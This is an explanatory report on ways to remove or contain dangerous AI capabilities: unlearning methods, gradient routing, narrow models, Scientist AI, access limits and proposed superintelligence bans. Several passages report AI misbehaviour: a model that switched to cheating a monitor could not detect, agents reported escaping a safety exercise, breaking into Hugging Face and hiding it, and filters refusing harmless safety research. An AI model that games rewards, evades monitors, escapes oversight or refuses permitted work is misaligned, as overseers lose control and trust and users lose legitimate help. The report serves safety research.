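The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess. Other facts are harder to remove because they can be deduced from facts still in the model. For example, a model trained to forget who Ben's grandmother is can still deduce it from who his mother is and who her mother is. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested family relationships and found that fully removing one fact can require removing more than ten. None of the four methods it tested could do this thoroughly without damaging too much of the model's other knowledge.

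### How RMU works

A standard unlearning method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from the creators of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and fine-tunes the model to minimise

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

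The first term is the squared distance between the hidden states for forget-domain text and cu, where u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push the hidden states in that direction. The second term compares the hidden states for other text with h₀, their values in the original model, and α sets the weight of this term.

The later layers therefore receive something close to noise when the text is about viral genetics and can't produce a sensible answer, but their input is almost unchanged for other texts.

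An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) used a similar method, but pushed the hidden states in a direction meant to represent ignorance. The team calculated this direction by comparing the model's hidden states for prompts like "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". One model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The team also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's hidden states. These did only slightly better than chance, which the team took as a sign that the knowledge wasn't merely hidden.

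### How the knowledge comes back

Unlearning methods such as RMU can leave most of the targeted knowledge in the model. Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained the models on some of these facts and tested them on the others. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so a model that got the others right must have kept them. For every method they tested, including RMU, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining.

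This figure slightly exaggerates the failure because it is a ratio of raw scores, which include lucky guesses. If the original model gets 60% on a four-option test, 88% of that score is about 53%, which recovers 79% of the original advantage over guessing.

Unlearned knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, and its WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then trained the model on ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. So a company that fine-tunes such a model to answer customers' questions could undo the safeguard by accident.

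RMU usually changes only a few layers, so most of the weights that store the knowledge are probably intact. Further training only has to reconnect them.

### Training a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's answers aren't enough to tell whether an ability is gone. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on both Korean and English text. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

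The team also trained a third model from random weights to give the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

That suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer makes a model unlearn something, then distills it by training a fresh model on its outputs. The fresh model learns the old one's behavior but never receives the knowledge that the old one has stopped showing. (The Decoder's explanation of Kimi K3's poor hacking scores relies on the same effect.) In the small models, adding distillation made relearning much slower than it was after unlearning alone, and in some cases almost as slow as after filtering.

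The drawback is that training a fresh model costs a great deal. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting it to 1 leaves only noise, so the developer starts from scratch. Values in between keep part of the old model, so training takes less time but removes the ability less thoroughly. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. The developer also needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

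The method did less well on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. The team thinks the results were weaker because they could retrain on only 0.015% as much text as Google used in pretraining. Developers often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, so they could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

### Sending knowledge to a known place

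Developers can't remove an ability from an ordinarily trained model by deleting a single part, because different abilities share components such as induction heads. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training method meant to make such deletion possible.

The gradient is the set of changes to the weights that the training algorithm calculates after each batch of text. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these changes, depending on the text. In one experiment, the team trained a model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests and trees:

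1. They added extra neurons (small processing units) to some layers of the network.
2. They trained the whole network from scratch. Ordinary stories changed the weights as usual. For chosen words in stories about trees, the extra neurons learned normally, but the original neurons in those layers learned more slowly, or even in reverse.
3. They deleted the extra neurons, then briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

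The team also found an effect they call absorption. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers in the hidden state. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, the network seems to process related text there too.

Gradient routing could help with documents that a filter misses, because much of what the model learns from them may still end up in the part the developer will delete.

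### How many mistakes can it tolerate?

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this with a simpler version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology, and used three rules:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved part.
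- Text labelled as something else passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They compared the result with two filters. The weak one removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more biology than either filter at any given level of other knowledge. It also preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, though less than the weak one. Masking took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

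To measure how well masking tolerates missing labels, the team trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. That percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With a filter instead of masking, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

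The removal was also hard to reverse. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model, the same as with the strict filter and seven times as many as with RMU. That is about two-thirds of the amount of biology in the original dataset, so the model was relearning much of the subject.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a model about a sixth the size of GPT-2. It was too small to have any dangerous abilities, so the team measured how well it predicted the text of biology articles instead of testing what it could do.

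### One network, several models

Filtering is also a problem when different users need different abilities, because a developer who wants five versions has to pretrain five models. In the study whose filter missed half the data, Roland and colleagues also tested a way to get all the versions from one training run.

A method called GRAM adds a small module to each layer for each of four restricted subjects. During training, text about virology, for example, passes through both the main network and the virology module. It always changes the module but changes the main network only half the time. The developer can later switch any module on or off. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and switching on all four at once worked even though the model had never trained that way.

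With complete labels, GRAM nearly matched filtering on both the subjects it removed and those it kept. With only half the data labeled, GRAM left the model as good at the restricted subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, whereas filtering left it as good as one 85% of the way through. GRAM did clearly better, but the model still had considerable ability in those subjects.

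This would make it cheaper to offer an expert version to registered biologists, as O'Brien suggested. A developer could also delete the modules before releasing the weights. The removal withstood a small amount of retraining about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that a larger retraining effort would partly restore the ability. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the developer's own post-training.

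*FlexOlmo* (2025) trains expert modules on separate datasets, so whoever runs the model can control which data it uses by including or leaving out modules. Leaving out a module should work well for removing knowledge of a private archive, because the model would not learn the archive's contents from any other dataset. It should work less well for virology, which the other datasets probably cover too.

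### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Some large models already consist of modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always active.

These experts don't specialise in subjects the way human experts do. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts a model needs to answer particular questions. Most of them mattered for only one question, and they were spread fairly evenly across the layers. So a developer can't remove a model's knowledge of virology by deleting a single expert.

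Jin and colleagues tried to confine hazardous abilities to parts of a model that can be deleted. Their method, REX, starts with a finished model and copies eight experts in each layer that the model uses much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the copies, and the model processes ordinary text without them. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light form of RMU to reduce any hazardous ability that remains.

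| Qwen3.5 | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU clean-up added | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The cleaned model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The second row shows that deleting the experts removed only about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. RMU removed much of the rest. Yet putting the experts back into the cleaned model raised its score to 80.8%, so they did contain the knowledge. Training seems to have given the new experts a full copy without erasing most of the original.

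The 42.8% in the last row, which the team emphasises, applies when the developer does the fine-tuning with the new experts still there to absorb hazardous knowledge. It is far below the 78.3% for RMU alone. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the 63.0% in the row above is a better guide to what happens when they fine-tune it. That figure comes from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to restore anything.

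REX is therefore more useful to developers for preparing a release than for protection afterwards. It still shows that some separation is possible in a model of realistic size without repeating pretraining.

### Removing a habit

Gradient routing may also help with abilities that come from reinforcement learning. Models in training sometimes earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might rewrite a test so that its code passes.

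Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, gave a model with 8 billion weights arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways, only one of which a monitor could detect. When the team penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model switched to a kind that the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of attempts.

The team then left the rewards unchanged and let flagged attempts change only a removable part of the network. After they deleted that part, the model almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The model gained nothing by learning to evade the monitor, because the monitor had no effect on the reward.

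### Comparing the methods

The table uses the biology results for RMU and REX on Qwen3.5. The fourth column gives the percentage of the drop in WMDP score that ordinary fine-tuning reversed.

| Method | What researchers removed | Cost to other abilities | Durability under retraining | Largest model tested (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | weapons-related biology and cybersecurity | none on MMLU | poor, 87% reversed | 35 billion |
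| Unlearning, then distillation | Korean, some arithmetic, WMDP subjects | MMLU 4.88% lower | close to filtering in small models | 2 billion |
| Selective gradient masking | Spanish, biology | 5–6% more computation | equal to strict filtering | 254 million |
| GRAM | virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | small | close to filtering against a small effort | 5 billion |
| REX | weapons-related biology and cybersecurity | MMLU 5 points lower | moderate, 60% reversed | 35 billion |

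The most durable results come from the smaller models, partly because masking and GRAM have to begin at the start of pretraining, and few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining at scale. A large developer could test whether these methods work on a model capable enough to be dangerous, but it would have to risk an expensive training run on a method that might make the model slightly worse.

### Can knowledge be separated from reasoning?

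REX mostly removed knowledge. The ten MMLU subjects closest to biology and health make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in score, depending on the model. Qwen3.5's score on school mathematics fell only from 85.8% to 83.3%. Removing cybersecurity from another model, Gemma 4, cut its mathematics score more, from 71.4% to 53.6%, though fine-tuning recovered most of the loss.

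A more radical design would keep all facts out of the weights. The model would learn to read and reason, but look up facts in an external database. FIDJI worked this way, so it could not have named Pierre Bérégovoy if its makers had deleted every document about him. A company could remove dangerous entries from such a database or show them only to approved users.

Keeping facts only in an external store is difficult because a language model memorises many facts from the texts that teach it to read and reason. A model that reads well can also use any other database connected to it, just as the filtered models in Deep Ignorance could use abstracts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their models. An external store therefore protects against misuse only while the company controls what the model can read.

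Removing a skill is possible in simple cases. Lee and colleagues had a small model unlearn multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best method left it with 1.3% accuracy on the unlearned operations and 80% on the ones it was meant to keep. But a more capable model could work out multiplication again through repeated addition.

Hacking is probably similar. The cybersecurity results in the table come from multiple-choice questions and from how well models predict papers on the subject, so they don't show whether a model could still break into a computer. If hacking skill comes mainly from programming, as Moonshot's experiment suggests, deleting it would mean deleting much of the model's programming ability too.

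## Can a powerful system still be limited to a narrow job?

If deleting a model's hacking skill also deletes much of its programming skill, a developer might do better to limit the job the whole system does. Sarah Edwards, a Labour MP, suggested a drastic way to do this at a parliamentary hearing with UK AISI in October 2026. She wasn't clear "why we need to train them on everything in the world", and asked whether the public sector could use models that do very specific tasks, which she thought would surely be easier to contain.

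### Models built for one job

The best example in Edwards's favour is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the second version does it:

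1. The system takes the protein's sequence and searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too, so paired changes are a clue that the positions are close.
3. A neural network uses these clues to estimate how the positions relate to each other, then places the atoms in space. It passes the result through the network several more times to refine it.

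The usual score for such predictions is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. It has about 93 million weights, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's number, and nobody needs to train it to refuse requests for computer viruses.

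AlphaFold had unusual advantages, though. Laboratories had already worked out about 170,000 protein structures for it to learn from, the input and output always have the same format, and anyone with a measured structure can check a prediction against it. Some public-sector jobs are similar, such as forecasting river levels or finding tumours in scans, but many others start with a letter from a member of the public, which has no fixed format.

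Suppose a tenant writes to the council that the ceiling has gone black again and her little boy can't stop coughing. To send this to the right team, a system has to take into account that the black stuff is probably mould, that mould can make breathing problems worse, and that a sick child makes a repair urgent. It could learn some of this from old repair requests. But people describe their problems in many different ways, and a model trained on a wide range of text handles unfamiliar descriptions much better than one trained only on those requests.

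In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, Irsoy and colleagues described a model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg had trained for finance. Almost half of its training text (345 billion of 708 billion tokens) was general. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT about 43%. GPT-4 was a stronger model overall, so this wasn't a fair test of specialisation, but a bank choosing between the two would care mostly about which gave more correct answers.

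In November Edwards's own committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a report on AI safety called *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It treats the ability to serve many purposes as what separates frontier AI from conventional tools. That describes the difficulty with her suggestion but doesn't quite answer her question. Some public-sector models don't need to train on everything, but the ones that deal with ordinary language usually work better if they do.

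The council can still get much of the containment Edwards wanted by restricting a general model's output. If the program that sorts letters can only name one of 16 departments, each answer carries at most log₂(16) = 4 bits of information. That is too little to teach anyone virology, even if the model knows a lot about viruses. If somebody hides instructions to the model in a letter, the worst likely result is that the letter goes to the wrong department. The council loses this protection if it also has the model draft replies.

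A narrow system can also be dangerous within its own subject. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that proposed new drug molecules and was normally penalized for toxic ones. As an experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, which would have been much harder. But the model needed no general knowledge to be worrying, so building a system for one purpose is only reassuring if both that purpose and its reverse are harmless.

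### Knowledge without goals

Another approach lets the system have as much knowledge as possible but tries to keep it from having goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Karnofsky's tool AI of 2012 would work out the best action and leave a person to carry it out. Scientist AI is supposed to go further, because its training would reward it only for accurate probabilities, not for achieving results in the world or pleasing users.

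The design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions:

p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(answer | question, theory) · p(theory | data)

The sum runs over the theories and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. The system is also meant to treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it. Unlike an ordinary language model, it should be able to predict that people will repeat a popular myth and still give the myth a low probability of being true.

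Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for research, and also as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete some old files from a hospital's computers. The guardrail has two theories. On the first, which has a probability of 95%, nobody uses the files and the chance of serious harm is 0.1%. On the second, the backup system depends on them, and the chance of harm is 40%. The overall risk is

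0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.021

If the hospital's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that considered only its favourite theory would have let it through.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had already worked out some of the mathematics for a more cautious version, which looks for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among those the system considers, it should remain plausible given enough data, so the pessimistic estimate is unlikely to be too low. But including the true theory is a big assumption, because a guardrail can't allow for a danger that appears in none of its theories.

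Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. The guardrail would have to apply a far stricter risk limit to each action or evaluate whole plans, and either would block more useful work.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working Scientist AI. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that June to build one. LawZero has to compete for talent and computing power with companies whose customers are paying for agents, and a finished Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which command is most likely to achieve some goal, run the command, report what happened and ask again. The system would only be giving honest probabilities, but the programmer's loop would use them to pursue the goal. So the design could protect people from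 an AI that develops its own goals, but preventing misuse by a person with bad goals would also require controlling who can use the system and what they can ask it.

### Limits on who may use a model

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave the model first to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues explain that the aim was to let defenders start fixing important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

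Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, and they did. But they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will also eventually help defenders more than attackers, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

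This makes Glasswing a head start, and its value depends on how quickly people can use the time. When Anthropic announced the programme, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Finding them was cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, one of them 27 years old. The human work was the slow part. Professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before they went out, so that false alarms wouldn't overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of this software. In the 198 reports checked by then, the reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, and Carlini and colleagues said they might eventually have to relax the human checks.

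Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about seven months after Glasswing began. The two companies used different tests, so it isn't clear how close K3.1 Pro comes to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. But anyone with the hardware can now run a model that is good at hacking, so defenders should plan on a head start of months rather than years.

#### One model for the public, another for experts

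Anthropic now has two lines of top models. Fable is for the public, while Mythos continues the line that began with the restricted preview. Users of Fable notice the difference when a guardrail interrupts them. One safety researcher, who pretrains models for experiments, found that the guardrails allowed ordinary training runs but flagged attempts to analyse chip efficiency. The researcher had to use Opus for those tasks instead. The guardrail was meant to limit help with AI research and development, but it also flagged this safety research because both use the same skills.

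Filters like these can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, even when their error rates are low. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early version of the programs Anthropic uses to screen questions and answers about weapons. The programs cut the share of attack prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and running the model took 23.7% more computation. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous. Filters with those error rates would stop about 96 of them, along with 38,000 harmless requests, which is roughly 400 for every dangerous one stopped. Most people will never notice if the filtered subject is as narrow as nerve agents, but many will if it is programming.

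O'Brien proposes two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and one with the missing biology added for registered experts. This deals with part of the problem, because the experts get fewer false alarms and a thief who steals the public version doesn't get the added biology. If a company instead runs the same weights behind two sets of filters, a thief who steals either version gets everything the model knows, including the biology.

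One problem with registration is that experts can be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would surely have qualified for the expert version. Registration still leaves records that might deter such a person or help investigators afterwards, and it keeps out most people without training, who far outnumber the experts. But a good researcher at a small university in a poor country may find it hard to prove who she is to a company in California.

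#### Why access limits fail for open weights

All of these limits depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the screening programs and pass copies to people whose identity nobody has checked. Even if the developer filtered the training data, one person can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else to use. The same can happen to a restricted model if someone steals its weights.

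The British committee listed insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the country's rules. Developers can't take back published weights, so they have to decide on access once, for everyone, before release. They can stage the release by giving the model only to defenders at first, but they can't undo the last stage.

### Limits written into law

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He wants governments to restrict that combination. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at driving, but it isn't general. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre thinks people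 can get most of what they want from AI, including cures and cheap expertise, from systems that lack at least one of the three properties.

He proposes that governments track large amounts of computing power and ban training runs that use more than 10^27 operations, as well as running any system at more than 10^20 operations per second. Below those caps, systems strong in all three properties would face the strictest rules, and their developers would be liable for harm even if they hadn't been careless. A developer could avoid the harshest liability by showing that its system was weak in one of the properties, which would give companies a financial reason to build tools.

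The caps are the easiest part to enforce because operations can be counted. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, a model with a trillion weights would reach the training cap after about 167 trillion tokens. But a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after three years a developer could do under the cap what once took 27 times as much computation.

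The combination of generality, intelligence and autonomy is harder to police because a general, intelligent model is so easy to turn into an agent. A company might train a model with only the first two properties, and a customer could then add autonomy in an afternoon. To be effective, the law has to consider what a system can easily be turned into.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

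Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write such a law in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

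The bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026, Associated Press) would pause development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. A company that broke the bans could be dissolved, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

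Supporters of the bill argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so a law is needed before one exists. Casar said cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the bill's announcement also cited a recent incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The agents had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide it. Supporters see a warning in this behavior from systems well short of superintelligence. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, which has not become law.

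Critics say the ban would catch systems people already use. The bill covers both superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that by the sponsors' own account, existing AI has those traits. The main definition has a similar problem. In 2025, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts in most comparisons on OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, and a prosecutor could plausibly call that matching people across a broad range of tasks. Cappelletti describes the definition as covering systems that exceed human ability, so the ban's reach may depend heavily on whether a system must exceed human ability or only match it.

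Supporters could reply that the bill should cover some of today's systems, since those are the ones that broke out. A harder problem for the bill is that developers often don't know what their systems can do. OpenAI, for example, discovered how good Astra was at hacking only by testing it after training. If certain abilities were illegal, a company's safest legal course might be to test less. However, the penalties described in the summary are for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, which might spare a company that discovers a forbidden ability by accident and reports it. Congress could make that protection explicit.

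The new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. This could mean training a model not to attack without permission, which developers already try to do, or removing its ability to attack, which no published method can do reliably in a model that still has to program well.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, is sympathetic to much of this. He has called for an AI agency since 2023, and Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies only to the United States. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but the American ban would take effect without them.

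### What each limit requires of people

| Limit | Developer | User | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built model | collects data for each job and gives up flexibility | needs a different system for each job | may win customers with one general model |
| Scientist AI | gives up selling agents and solves open research problems | carries out or approves actions | must not turn similar systems into agents |
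| Restricted access | keeps the weights secure, screens requests and checks identities | puts up with refusals or proves who they are | must not publish equally capable weights |
| Legal limits | counts computation, tests for forbidden abilities and may have to stop | waits longer for more capable systems | must face the same law, or an equivalent one abroad |

The last column matters most for misuse, because a criminal will use whichever capable model has the weakest limits. It matters less for accidents, because a hospital that uses a narrow model to read scans avoids the risk of that model doing something unexpected on its network, whatever other hospitals buy.

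Edwards was asking about the public sector, where the government is the customer and can insist on narrow systems or restricted outputs without anyone else's agreement. The government has much less control over what people in Britain can get elsewhere. Her committee points out that firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models.
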